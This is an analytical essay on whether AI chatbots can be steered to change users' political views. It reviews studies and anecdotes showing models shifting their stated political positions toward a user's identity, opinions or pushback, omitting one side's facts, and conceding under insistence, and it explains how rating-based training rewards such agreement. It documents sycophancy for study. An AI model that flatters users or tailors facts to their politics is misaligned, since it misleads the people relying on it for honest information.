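# Whether chatbots can be steered to change their users' political views

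## The claim that persuading a chatbot is futile, and how to test it

Millions of people put political questions to AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey from earlier that year in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information. Governments, campaigns and private individuals therefore have a reason to try to change what chatbots say about immigration, abortion or a budget dispute, in the hope of reaching people who ask.

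One objection is that trying to persuade a chatbot is futile. On this view, chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, so a position that someone argues or trains into one will give way as soon as a user with different views starts talking to it. Whether the objection is right depends on several separate facts about the models and their users.

In *ChatGPT Blames Republicans for Shutdown*, Joe Fried (2025), an American accountant who writes about elections, describes asking ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025 which party was more responsible for that year's US government shutdown. ChatGPT first assigned the larger share to Republicans. Fried sent back six objections, among them that Al Jazeera and the Guardian lean left, that the House had already passed a funding bill without conditions, and that the analysis ought to start from the recorded votes. ChatGPT accepted all six and gave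 Senate Democrats the primary responsibility. Fried then logged in under another identity, asked the same question, and got the original verdict. When he asked why nothing had changed, ChatGPT replied that what users type does not update the underlying model. That is broadly correct, but a chatbot produces statements about its own training in the same way as any other text, so they are poor evidence of how it works. The account also comes from one person and covers only a few exchanges.

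Immigration, the running example below, poses a similar problem. For *Hey ChatGPT*, Carrasquillo (2026) asked the four most popular chatbots whether immigration is a threat to the United States, and writes that responses to simple questions on the subject can vary significantly.

### How a chatbot produces a political answer

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) distinguishes the language model, a trained network, from the product people use, which adds instructions and filters to the model. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word across a very large collection of text. Its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, store what it learns. If someone asks a model for the capital of France at this stage, it may well continue with another question, about the capital of Germany.

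Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on prompts paired with good responses. Then, in the standard version, human raters rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to score answers as the raters would, and developers adjust the assistant to give answers that score well. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Timoneda gives this preference as the reason for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the evidence supports.

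The weights then stay fixed until the developer trains again. Whatever else shapes an answer reaches the model as text that it processes at the moment of answering:

- the system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or operator that comes before the user's first message;
- retrieval, a search for web pages or documents related to the question;
- memory and custom instructions, which carry facts about the user from one chat to the next;
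- the conversation so far, which the model takes in again before each reply.

Fried's six objections were in the last of these, so they could affect the next answer but would not carry over to a new login. If he had stayed in his own account with memory switched on, some trace of them might have been kept. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tests this kind of carry-over by giving ChatGPT the political remarks of three invented personas through memory and custom instructions. Filters may also block a request or alter a reply before the user sees it. Developers disclose only part of this, and Timoneda notes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour.

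A model's baseline lean is the position it expresses when it has no information about the user. Brookings' *The politics of AI* made an early attempt to measure one in April 2023. The testers told ChatGPT to reply only "Support" or "Not support" and opened a new session for each statement. "Undocumented immigrants benefit American society" drew "Support" and the opposite statement drew "Not support", three times out of three. However, a forced choice can produce an opinion that the model would not otherwise give. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an essay from the same year, reports that GPT-4 declined to give a view on 52 of 62 political statements when asked openly, but answered directly about 80% of the time when it had to pick an option. "Stated opinion" below therefore means the position in an answer, whether or not the model holds a matching belief.

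### Who is doing the persuading

A chatbot user such as Fried controls the conversation and perhaps the memory attached to one account. An outsider can't access other people's conversations but may get published text into the pretraining data or search results. Gwern, in *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, advises writers who want this to make their work easy to find and copy, and some political actors publish material mainly for chatbots to pick up. The developer controls post-training, the system prompt and the filters. An operator, a company that builds a service on someone else's model, usually controls at least the system prompt.

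The futility argument applies to some of these people much more than others. It barely applies to the developer, who can set both the model's political lean and how much it adapts to each user. Timoneda tested six systems and found that all of them adapted to the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, while several held back on abortion. He concludes that restraint on politics is a policy rather than an inability to adapt. If so, a developer who found that adaptation was cancelling out a favoured message could train the model to adapt less.

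### The claim in four premises

Each published version of the claim makes only part of the argument. Lisikh's *ChatGPT* (2023) comes closest in wording. After months of arguing with the chatbot about Covid vaccines (his claims about the vaccines are unreliable), he called trying to change its outlook "futile", because nothing said in a chat enters the network until the next round of training. Cory Doctorow had made a similar complaint that January in Pluralistic's *“Conversational” AI Is Really Bad At Conversations* (2023), likening ChatGPT to a debating opponent whose concessions do not last.

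Scott Alexander is also pessimistic about outsiders' influence on models, but for a different reason. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, he asks whether a good essay for atheism would make future models more atheist, and answers that "alignment will dominate training data." Companies will impose neutrality on a subject as sensitive as religion, whatever the training data contains. Even if they didn't, one essay would add very little to the mass of earlier writing. His argument doesn't depend on a model adapting to its user, so it could be true even if the futility argument is false.

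The adaptation comes from a different set of writers. Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026) reports researchers' warnings that sycophantic models simply validate the political views a user already has. Joining these pieces gives the following argument, which is a reconstruction and not the stated position of any of the writers above:

1. A model's stated opinion moves towards the user's.
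2. What a user wins in one conversation does not reach other users.
3. Adaptation cancels whatever lean training data or web content gives the model.
4. A message fitted to the user leaves the user's view unchanged.

A much-watched video from March 2026, in which US Senator Bernie Sanders questioned Claude about AI and privacy, bears on the first two. As Mike Masnick recounts in Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026), Sanders asked whether there should be a moratorium on AI data centres. Claude weighed the trade-offs and leaned towards targeted rules on data. When Sanders replied that industry money would block any such rules, Claude endorsed the moratorium and described its earlier answer as naive. Masnick, who calls the chatbot "a mirror, not a source", then ran his own interview. He told Claude beforehand what he hoped to show, and got answers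 critical of Sanders's questions.

Masnick may be too quick to treat the reversal as plain sycophancy. Sanders had raised a new point, that the alternative was politically impossible, and asked for a judgment "given that reality". A person might reasonably change their answer too. The chatbot conceded so quickly and completely that it does look like flattery, but one exchange isn't enough to tell whether it was flattering Sanders or responding to his argument.

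The video also had more than two million views, so this win reached other people as a recording, although it didn't change the model. *You're absolutely right, Senator*, a forum post about the episode, reports acquaintances saying "even AI agrees." The premise that a user's win stays in one conversation therefore applies only to the model's weights, not to what users do with a transcript, and it stops being true if a developer later trains on the chats.

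The philosopher Dan Williams opposes the premise that adapting to each user cancels a chatbot's political lean. According to the summary in Hvylya's *Anti-Social Media*, he argues that chatbots systematically shift public opinion away from populist narratives and towards expert consensus. That could not happen if chatbots simply repeated each user's own opinions.

For an outsider's published material, the claim of futility holds only if the lean the material creates in a chatbot never reaches users or has no effect on them. Evidence that chatbots adapt to their users only partly supports this, because a model can move some way towards a user's views and still keep most of its lean.

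### Changing the conclusion and changing the presentation

"Adaptation" can mean two things, and the futility argument depends on only one of them. Suppose a builder worried about wages and the manager of a care home that cannot fill its vacancies both ask a chatbot whether their country should admit more immigrants. In position adaptation, the chatbot changes its conclusion to suit the user, telling the builder that immigration should fall and the manager that it should rise. In framing adaptation, only the arguments, tone or examples change. The chatbot might tell both that immigration should rise modestly, but focus on wage studies with the builder and staffing with the manager.

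Framing adaptation does not support the futility argument. Both users still receive the same political lean, presented in a way that suits each of them, which may make it more persuasive. A finding that a chatbot "personalises" its political answers is therefore little evidence either way until someone checks whether its conclusions also changed.

The direction of a change also matters, because answers vary from run to run and a difference between the answers two users get may mean nothing. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models discuss international conflicts, compares pairs of responses that differ only in the user's stated nationality and sorts them into four outcomes: a shift towards the user's country, a shift away from it, a difference with no direction, and no difference. Only a surplus of shifts towards the user's country counts as political sycophancy.

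Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, test for position adaptation by asking the same policy question once about "undocumented migrants" and once about "illegal immigrants", and find that such changes in wording sometimes reverse which side of an issue a model supports. They argue that an evaluation should report both a model's default position and how far that position shifts in response to political signals from the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models respond more to an opinion the user has stated and others more to a label such as the user's party.

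### An illustration with numbers

A few lines of arithmetic show how the premises fit together. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding. Put views on immigration on a scale from −100 (far more open) to +100 (far more restrictive). Let b be the chatbot's baseline lean, u the user's view, and a the degree of position adaptation, where 0 means that the chatbot ignores the user's politics and 1 means that it matches them. The stated position is

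s = b + a(u − b)

and the user then moves by p(s − u), where p is the fraction of the gap that one conversation closes.

If a chatbot leans mildly open (b = −20), a user is fairly restrictive (u = 40), a = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the chatbot's stated position is −20 + 0.5 × 60 = +10. The user closes a tenth of the 30-point gap and ends at 37. If outsiders publish enough material to shift the chatbot's baseline by 10 points, to −10, its stated position becomes +15 and the user ends at 37.5, half a point higher than without the campaign.

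Substituting the first formula into the second shows that the user moves by p(1 − a)(b − u), so each point of change in the baseline moves the user by p(1 − a). The table keeps p at 0.1 and varies the adaptation.

| Adaptation (a) | Stated position, before and after the campaign | User's final view, before and after | Effect of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20, −10 | 34, 35 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | +10, +15 | 37, 37.5 | 0.5 |
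| 0.9 | +34, +35 | 39.4, 39.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | +40, +40 | 40, 40 | 0 |

As long as p is above zero, the outside effort is wholly futile only if a = 1. Strong adaptation short of that makes the effort inefficient rather than futile, and half a point per user may still interest a campaign that reaches millions.

The effect of the campaign does not depend on u. A user at −60 would hear −40 before the campaign and −35 after it, far from what the restrictive user hears, but would also end up half a point higher. Two people can get opposite-sounding answers from the same chatbot while an outside push moves both equally. Fried's experience, in which the chatbot blamed the Democrats under one login and the Republicans under the next, is compatible with that.

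In these terms, Masnick's mirror is a chatbot with a = 1, and Williams must think that a is well below 1. Fried's arguments changed s during one chat but did not change b. The arithmetic is crude. It uses a single value for a, although in Timoneda's tests a varies by system, by topic and sometimes by the side the user is on. It does not account for refusals to answer. It also assumes that a user who hears his own view repeated does not change his view, but a fluent restatement with new arguments might make him more extreme or more certain.

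### How researchers measure a change of view

The number p has to come from experiments on people. In a typical design, participants rate their agreement with a statement, or their preference between two candidates, on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to a treatment group, which has the political conversation, or a control group, which does not. Afterwards, everyone gives the rating again. If the treatment group goes from 52 to 57 and the control group from 52 to 53, the attitude shift is 4 points. Subtracting the control group's change removes drift that would have occurred anyway. The result depends on what the control group did instead. Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect in the world is its effect compared with whatever it replaces, which may be a newspaper, a friend or nothing.

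Point shifts on different scales can't be compared directly. The −100 to +100 scale above is twice as wide as the usual one, so the imaginary user's 3-point shift would be 1.5 points in most experiments. Researchers often divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 4-point shift is 0.16 standard deviations. On a polarising question, where answers cluster at the two ends and the standard deviation is nearer 40, the same shift is 0.10 standard deviations.

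Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an AFP report, describes experiments in which chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump towards Kamala Harris by almost 4 points on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author, said that about one in 25 American respondents, and roughly one in ten in the other two countries, changed how they said they would vote, though he noted that intentions are not votes. These experiments tested directed persuasion, in which researchers told the chatbot which way to push. A latent slant, a lean in ordinary answers that nobody requested, could well have a smaller p.

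Some studies report the share of people who changed sides, which is easier to understand but also easier to misread. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) found that 29% of participants moved from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one after a short talk with ChatGPT. The study had no untreated group, so we can't tell how many of them, if any, would have changed their answers without the conversation. The beliefs were also factual, such as the claim that immigrants commit more crimes than US citizens, which evidence can address. Goel expects it to be much harder to shift a belief such as "there is too much immigration", which may rest on fairness, scarcity or national identity.

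## How a chatbot's political answers change with what it knows of the user

The degree of position adaptation, *a* in the arithmetic above, has to be measured in experiments on models. Researchers ask a model the same political question several times, changing only the information it has about the user, and compare the answers. Most of the tests below stop after one answer, before the user can argue back. Models adapt to the user in all of these tests, but how far they adapt varies a good deal.

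### Why training on ratings rewards agreement

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that his country is letting in too many immigrants, and asks whether the country should admit fewer. The chatbot shows him two answers. In answer A, it says yes and cites pressure on wages and housing. In answer B, it says the evidence on wages is mixed and recommends a modest increase in immigration. Both answers read well and he can't quickly check either, and he rates A higher.

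In an invented example, 70 of 100 users like him and 70 of 100 users who want more immigration prefer the answer that agrees with them. A chatbot that always recommends cuts wins 70 comparisons in the first group and 30 in the second, which is half of the total. A chatbot that always recommends an increase also wins half. A chatbot that agrees with each user wins 140 out of 200.

In post-training, the scoring model usually learns from such ratings through the formula

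P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. To reproduce a 70% preference, the scoring model has to put the agreeing answer about 0.85 points higher, whichever side the user is on. Agreement then earns more on average than any fixed position, so the chatbot learns to pick up the user's politics from the prompt and match them. It can end up agreeing far more than 70% of the time, because the agreeing answer has the higher score in every comparison. In practice other qualities also count towards the score, and developers usually limit how far this stage can move the model.

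According to a summary by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2023) found that models repeatedly agreed with the answer a user preferred, and that training on human ratings could make this worse. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) examined such ratings and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Ratings may not be the only cause, because pretraining text also links kinds of people with kinds of opinions. A model that predicts text well may therefore continue a conservative's conversation differently from a liberal's.

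In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal, and that its changes together had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The complaints were mostly about praise for people's ideas and decisions, not about politics, but the episode is still good evidence that how sycophantic a chatbot is depends on its developer's training choices and can change quickly.

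### A stated identity

The simplest cue to a user's politics is a political label. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models multiple-choice questions from American surveys and opened some prompts with a label, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." On 500 questions that divide the two parties, they measured whether each model's answers were closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. Without a label, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of questions, depending on the model. A progressive-Democrat label raised this to 85–93%, and the conservative-Republican label lowered it to 14–43%.

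The chosen answers changed on many questions, so this was position adaptation, but it was incomplete. Every model stayed closer to Democrats on at least one in seven questions, and GPT-4o remained left of centre on a separate questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, even for the conservative. One weakness of the prompt is that a model could treat it as a request to answer the way a conservative would.

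On a finer measure of distance, the model moved about eight times as far to the right as to the left. Some asymmetry follows from the earlier formula. If the baseline is −20, the progressive user is at −60 and the conservative user is at +60, then the conservative is twice as far from the baseline, so the model moves twice as far for that user. For a ratio of eight, the baseline would have to be about −47, close to the progressive's view.

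Törnberg and Schimmel propose that when a survey question comes with no information about the asker, the models assume the asker expects a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. They also asked which option the asker wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time when the asker had no label, 87% when the asker was labeled progressive, and 19% when labeled conservative. These results are suggestive, but a model that leans left might name its own answer as the one the asker wants, and Törnberg and Schimmel warn that such reports may not reflect what drives the output. If the proposal is right, part of the baseline lean that questionnaires record comes from the models adapting to the academic they assume is asking.

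Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used short biographies to test how a user's identity affects chatbots' answers. The test was part of POLI-SHIFT, a larger experiment covering ten models and ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers wrote 2,700 biographies by combining political ideology with race, gender, age and education, and followed each with multiple-choice questions from national election surveys. Eight of the ten models gave enough data to analyse, and the answers of all eight moved towards the user's stated ideology. Race, gender, age and education made little difference.

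On a five-point scale, the gap between a chatbot's answers to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. If liberals' and conservatives' own answers differed by 2 points on average, a chatbot that fully matched its users would also show a gap of 2, so the measured gaps imply an *a* of roughly 0.3 to 0.74. If their answers were at opposite ends of the scale, 4 points apart, *a* would be roughly 0.15 to 0.37. In both cases, the chatbots keep a substantial part of their baseline lean.

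Some models decline to answer when given a user's biography. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the biography prompts on the first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% even after retries, and failed to answer more often for conservative users than for liberal ones. The analysis therefore excluded Gemini.

### A label compared with an opinion

A user may also state a view without giving a label. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* compares how 13 models respond to labels and to stated views. The researchers wrote 450 policy dilemmas on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, and paired each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air-quality rules bring 22% more new investment projects in renewable energy and 12% higher compliance costs for manufacturers.

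Each model then wrote a comment of up to 200 words on the news item, under four conditions:

- the news item alone, as a baseline;
- the item plus a profile of the user, drawn from one of nine political groups that the Pew Research Center has described;
- the item plus a first-person opinion that gave no clue to the user's identity;
- the item plus both.

Three judging models, two of which were among the 13 models tested, scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The researchers took the average shift from baseline for right-leaning cues and subtracted the average shift for left-leaning ones. A positive result means the model's comments shifted towards the user's politics.

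| Model | Profile alone | Opinion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

All 13 models moved towards the position that the profile implied, though the user had expressed no view on the issue. Most also moved towards an opinion the user stated, but Qwen3-32B barely did (1.1), and Kimi-K2.5 moved away from it, leaning left when the user argued for the right and vice versa. Training a model to answer one-sided arguments with the opposing case could produce this, but the study doesn't establish a cause.

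Models that changed their answers more when given a user's profile tended to change them less when the user stated an opinion. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two effects was ρ = −0.76, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. A test that used only stated opinions would rate Kimi-K2.5 as resistant to sycophancy, although it moved further than almost any other model when given a profile. The exact correlation is uncertain with so few models. The profile prompt also told the model that it was writing for a user with this background, which invites some tailoring. Part of the difference between models may therefore come from how literally they follow instructions.

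When the user gave both a profile and an opinion, the two effects were not simply additive. The combined shifts averaged 3.8 to 7.1 points, compared with 6.6 to 10.5 points for the sum of the shifts each produced alone. In some cases the profile outweighed the opinion. For example, when a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right. However, GPT-4.1 wrote these opinions in the voice of each group, and one published example, labelled right-leaning but written for a left-wing persona, ends by calling for paid family leave to be a right. If many of the opinions fit the persona better than the label, the conflicts between profile and opinion were weaker than the labels suggest.

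Chatbots don't always adapt more to a user with a stronger political label. Six of the 13 models changed their answers less for "Faith and Flag Conservatives", the group furthest to the right, than for "Committed Conservatives". Some of the six switched to a detached analysis of how the news item would appeal to such a group.

The scores combine changes in the model's position with changes in its framing. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was given the profile of a Faith and Flag Conservative who opposed the air-quality rules. It described the rules as well-intentioned, emphasized the burden on small businesses and families, and suggested a more balanced approach. It did not recommend repealing the rules, yet the judges scored its answer +8.5. A shift of several points may therefore mean that the model emphasized different concerns and left its conclusion vague.

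The judges also found that the share of comments leaving out one side's facts rose from 9% at baseline to 20% with a profile and 28% with an opinion. The share treating one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 30% and 38%. Omitting facts falls between the two kinds of adaptation, since a reader who sees only one side's evidence may draw that side's conclusion without the chatbot stating it.

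In a further test on five models, the researchers used the system prompt to give each model a political persona of its own. The persona moved the model's starting position considerably but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's cues then moved the model. In the formula, an operator's partisan system prompt therefore changes *b* and leaves *a* roughly the same.

### Loaded words and loaded premises

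Many users reveal their politics through the way they phrase a question. The wording test in POLI-SHIFT swaps terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Answers to the two versions of a question differed by an average of 0.74 points on the five-point scale. The difference was smallest for immigration, at 0.28 points, and was more than 1 point for both the war in Gaza and gun control.

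Changing the terms usually affected how strongly a model supported a position without switching its side. It switched the side in 16.9% of question pairs for the seven models with openly published weights, and in 4.2% for the three closed commercial ones. Individual models differed widely, however. In the multiple-choice version, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

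A premise goes further than a loaded word because it asserts something. One question about immigration might begin with pressure on public services, another with migrants' contribution to economic growth. Opposing premises moved answers apart by an average of 1.14 points. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues interpret this result cautiously because the paired prompts were separate formulations, not one question with a word changed. A model that accepts that migrants contribute to growth has agreed with a factual claim and may not have changed its position on immigration policy. The premise result is therefore weaker evidence that models adapt their positions than the wording result, even though the premise effect is larger.

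### Memory and past conversations

A chatbot with memory can pick up political cues from what the user said weeks earlier on another subject. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, the study of ChatGPT with three invented personas, gave the two political personas opposing views on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes. Neither persona mentioned a party or immigration.

ChatGPT showed framing adaptation when asked whether voter registration should be necessary in America. It always said yes, but it discussed problems with the present system in its answers for the Democratic persona and not in those for the Republican persona. On immigration and national identity, all the answers included benefits and drawbacks, but only the Republican persona with custom instructions was told that large-scale immigration might depress wages or strain public services.

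The recommendations did change when the question was more open. When the Republican persona with custom instructions asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested finishing physical border barriers and enforcing immigration law. For the Democratic persona, it suggested automatic voter registration, an end to gerrymandering and investment in clean energy. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* also finds that the answers from a blank account shared more words with the Democratic persona's answers than with the Republican persona's, which is consistent with a baseline that leans left. However, the comparison covers eight questions on GPT-4o, mostly with one answer per condition. ChatGPT's choice of news stories varied widely between two days for the same account, so chance could explain some of the other differences.

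The Republican persona argued against diversity programmes in 20 messages, but ChatGPT kept responding with counterarguments and stored the view in memory only after a direct instruction to remember it. ChatGPT stored the Democratic persona's support for the same programmes after one sentence, though that persona had already spent eight messages discussing abortion.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 American students used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary queries over two weeks, averaging about 90 queries each. The researchers then asked GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, including immigration. They generated each explanation once with the student's history and once without it, and the students rated on a four-point scale how similar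 each version was to their own views.

Adding the history made no significant difference on average, but the effect depended on whether it revealed the student's politics. Students judged that GPT 4.1 Mini had inferred their views at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. When a model inferred the student's views very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point closer to those views than when it inferred nothing. This is a modest change, and the ratings don't show whether the model reversed a position. It could have picked a policy the student would like more, because the prompt let it choose which one to explain.

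Summaries of a user may have more effect than the conversations themselves, at least outside politics. Jain and colleagues also gave models personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and counted how often a model failed to suggest that the user was at all at fault. Adding a memory profile, which summarized the user's conversations, raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Jain and colleagues did not test memory profiles on political questions, and ChatGPT's own memory may work differently from their summaries.

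### Why questionnaires and open answers can disagree

A multiple-choice question can turn a small change into a reversal, because a slight push moves a model near the middle of the scale to the other side. In free text, the model can give both sides and change only its emphasis. In POLI-SHIFT, loaded terms reversed the answers of the seven open-weight models in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs but only 9.8% of free-text pairs. Premises in the question, by contrast, had larger effects in free text for eight of the ten models, perhaps because a written answer has room to develop what the question assumed. Models took the same side of an issue in both formats in about 71% of matched cases.

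Free-text answers are difficult to score because someone has to decide what position each one expresses. The reversal rate for these answers ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on which model judged them.

A model's answers to yes-or-no questions may also reflect a tendency to say yes or no rather than a political position. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) tried to move models left or right and then asked them questions about economic and personal freedom. System prompts that told the models to take a left or right position had little effect on most of them. Sample answers to other political questions, placed in the user's message, worked better, and more samples produced larger shifts. But when the researchers rewrote the test questions so that "yes" meant the opposite, most models shifted in the wrong direction. One possible reason is that the samples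 had changed how likely the models were to say yes or no, whatever the question. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included similar questionnaires. Gemma 2 and the small GPT-5 models still shifted in the intended direction on the rewritten questions. The GPT-5 models also did so in all six languages of a later test that mixed both versions.

The same model can adapt much more under one method than the other. Llama 3.3-70B hardly changed its answers in the English version of that later test, but it was the most responsive of the 13 models to a stated opinion when writing free comments. The cues also differed, so format alone can't explain the gap, but no single figure for how much a model adapts will hold across tests.

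### Whether adaptation is just good help

A defender of these models could say that a good adviser also adapts to people's priorities. If one user says that border security matters most to her and another is worried about staffing care homes, a helpful chatbot may well give them different answers about which of two immigration bills to support. Jain and colleagues accept that some mirroring may be useful in personal advice, but they consider it inappropriate in political discussion.

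This defence works best when the user has supplied something relevant, as Senator Sanders did when he gave Claude an additional argument. The ChatGPT personas had said nothing about immigration, so the advice about border barriers came from an assumption about people who oppose abortion and gun control. In the 13-model study, the opinions without a profile used only facts from the news item and did not describe the user's values, so a model that moved towards such an opinion had learned only which side the user took.

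A chatbot that adapts legitimately would also give both users the same evidence, since whether immigration lowers wages doesn't depend on who is asking. It would then explain which bill suits which priority and say that its recommendation depends on the priority. The 13-model study could not test whether models would disclose this, because its prompt forbade them to mention the user's persona. But the increase in omitted facts is evidence against legitimate adaptation.

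Researchers can test more directly whether a model agrees because of a claim's content or because the user believes it. They present the same claim once as the user's own belief and once as somebody else's. If only the content matters, the model should agree equally often in both cases, and any extra agreement with the user is sycophancy. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Wang and colleagues, in which models agreed more often with beliefs stated in the first person than with the same kind of belief stated in the third person.

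## What happens when a user argues with a chatbot

A user who dislikes a chatbot's first answer can argue back, as Fried and Senator Sanders did. Disagreeing, repeating a point or making an argument often moves the chatbot further toward the user's position as the conversation goes on. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the question, and the change seldom affects anyone outside the conversation.

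### Giving way, revising and holding firm

A chatbot gives way if it changes its stated opinion because the user keeps insisting, and revises if it changes its opinion because the user has offered a good reason. It holds firm if it keeps its opinion, which is a fault when the user's evidence is strong.

Researchers can rarely tell from a single transcript whether a chatbot changed its answer in response to the user's insistence or the user's reasons, because people who insist usually give reasons too. Researchers could separate the two by running two versions of a conversation in which, for example, a chatbot recommends a modest increase in immigration and the user objects four times. In one version, the user only repeats that he disagrees. In the other, he sends the same number of messages in the same tone but adds a relevant fact that the model could not have known, such as the result of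 a wage survey from last week.

| Response | Insistence alone | Insistence with new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way | Position changes | Position changes about as much |
| Revising | Position stays | Position changes |
| Holding firm | Position stays | Position stays |

Many models will both give way and revise their position. In a made-up example on the earlier scale from −100 to +100, insistence alone moves the chatbot from −20 to +10, and insistence with the survey moves it from −20 to +15. Of the 35 points, 30 then come from giving way and 5 from revision.

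The test also needs a version in which the added fact is irrelevant, since a model might change its answer in response to anything that looks like an argument. The evidence has to be new to the model, not just new to the conversation. The standard arguments about immigration appear many times in pretraining data, so repeating one gives the model little reason to change its answer. None of the experiments below makes exactly this comparison, but several include parts of it.

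### Pressing for an answer

The mildest way for a user to pressure a chatbot is to demand a straight answer without saying which answer they want. Timoneda tested this in 7,500 conversations with six systems. In most conversations, a scripted user revealed a view over several messages, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct reply. Two judging models scored the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

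Timoneda distinguishes a moderate opinion from no opinion. A chatbot that says it finds merit on both sides counts as taking a position, but one that lists each side's arguments without endorsing either counts as refusing, as does one that says it holds no views. If refusals scored 5, a chatbot that refused everyone could have the same average as one that agreed with everyone.

GPT-5.5 refused only 7% of the time on abortion. Its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users, 4.8 for strongly conservative users, and 6.8 when it had no information about the user. If the strongly liberal and strongly conservative users' views are at 10 and 0, *a* is about 0.36. The other five systems refused at least 76% of the time, and Gemma 4 always refused. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in very few to anyone else. DeepSeek V4 Flash rarely answered,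 but its answers ranged from 8.2 for strong liberals to 0.1 for strong conservatives.

When a chatbot refused to give an opinion, it had often already expressed one. By the user's fourth opening statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 6.9 for strong liberals and 2.9 for strong conservatives, although it then refused about three-quarters of the direct questions. This part of the analysis was exploratory and covers only abortion.

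Users can also get a chatbot to take a position by asking repeatedly. In an earlier set of conversations, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers before users pressed it a second time. After the second press, it took one with 56% of strongly liberal users. But pressing a model for a direct answer doesn't necessarily move it towards the user's view. On climate change, each press moved Grok 4.3 about 0.85 points towards the scientific consensus on a ten-point scale, with the user's identity held constant.

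### Arguing for a side

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger pressure on 13 models. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, including abortion, gun access, pensions and vaccines. In the direct version, the simulated user kept asking for the model's opinion. In the debate version, the simulated user argued with growing intensity, using facts, data and international comparisons, without ever asking for the model's opinion. Each model faced one user who supported a claim, one who opposed it and one who was undecided.

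The researchers classed a model as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent. The median model did this on 50% of topics in the direct version and 79% in the debate version. The paper's abstract describes the debate rate as two to three times higher, which is true of some models but not of the medians. The share of answers that matched the user's side rose from 22% at the first turn to 71% at the fifth in the direct version, and from 41% to 78% in the debate version.

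A model that ended up agreeing with simulated users on both sides may have weighed the evidence fairly rather than given way, since each user presented only one side's evidence. A further test by Nogueira and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They took 200 cases in which a model had favoured one side when talking to the undecided user, and had three different models argue the other side. Claude Opus 4.6 reversed 71% of these positions, and two weaker models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sabiazinho-4, reversed 59% each. If the weaker models argued less well, the difference of 12 percentage points suggests that argument quality has some effect. But the weaker models still reversed most of the positions, which fits giving way better than careful revision.

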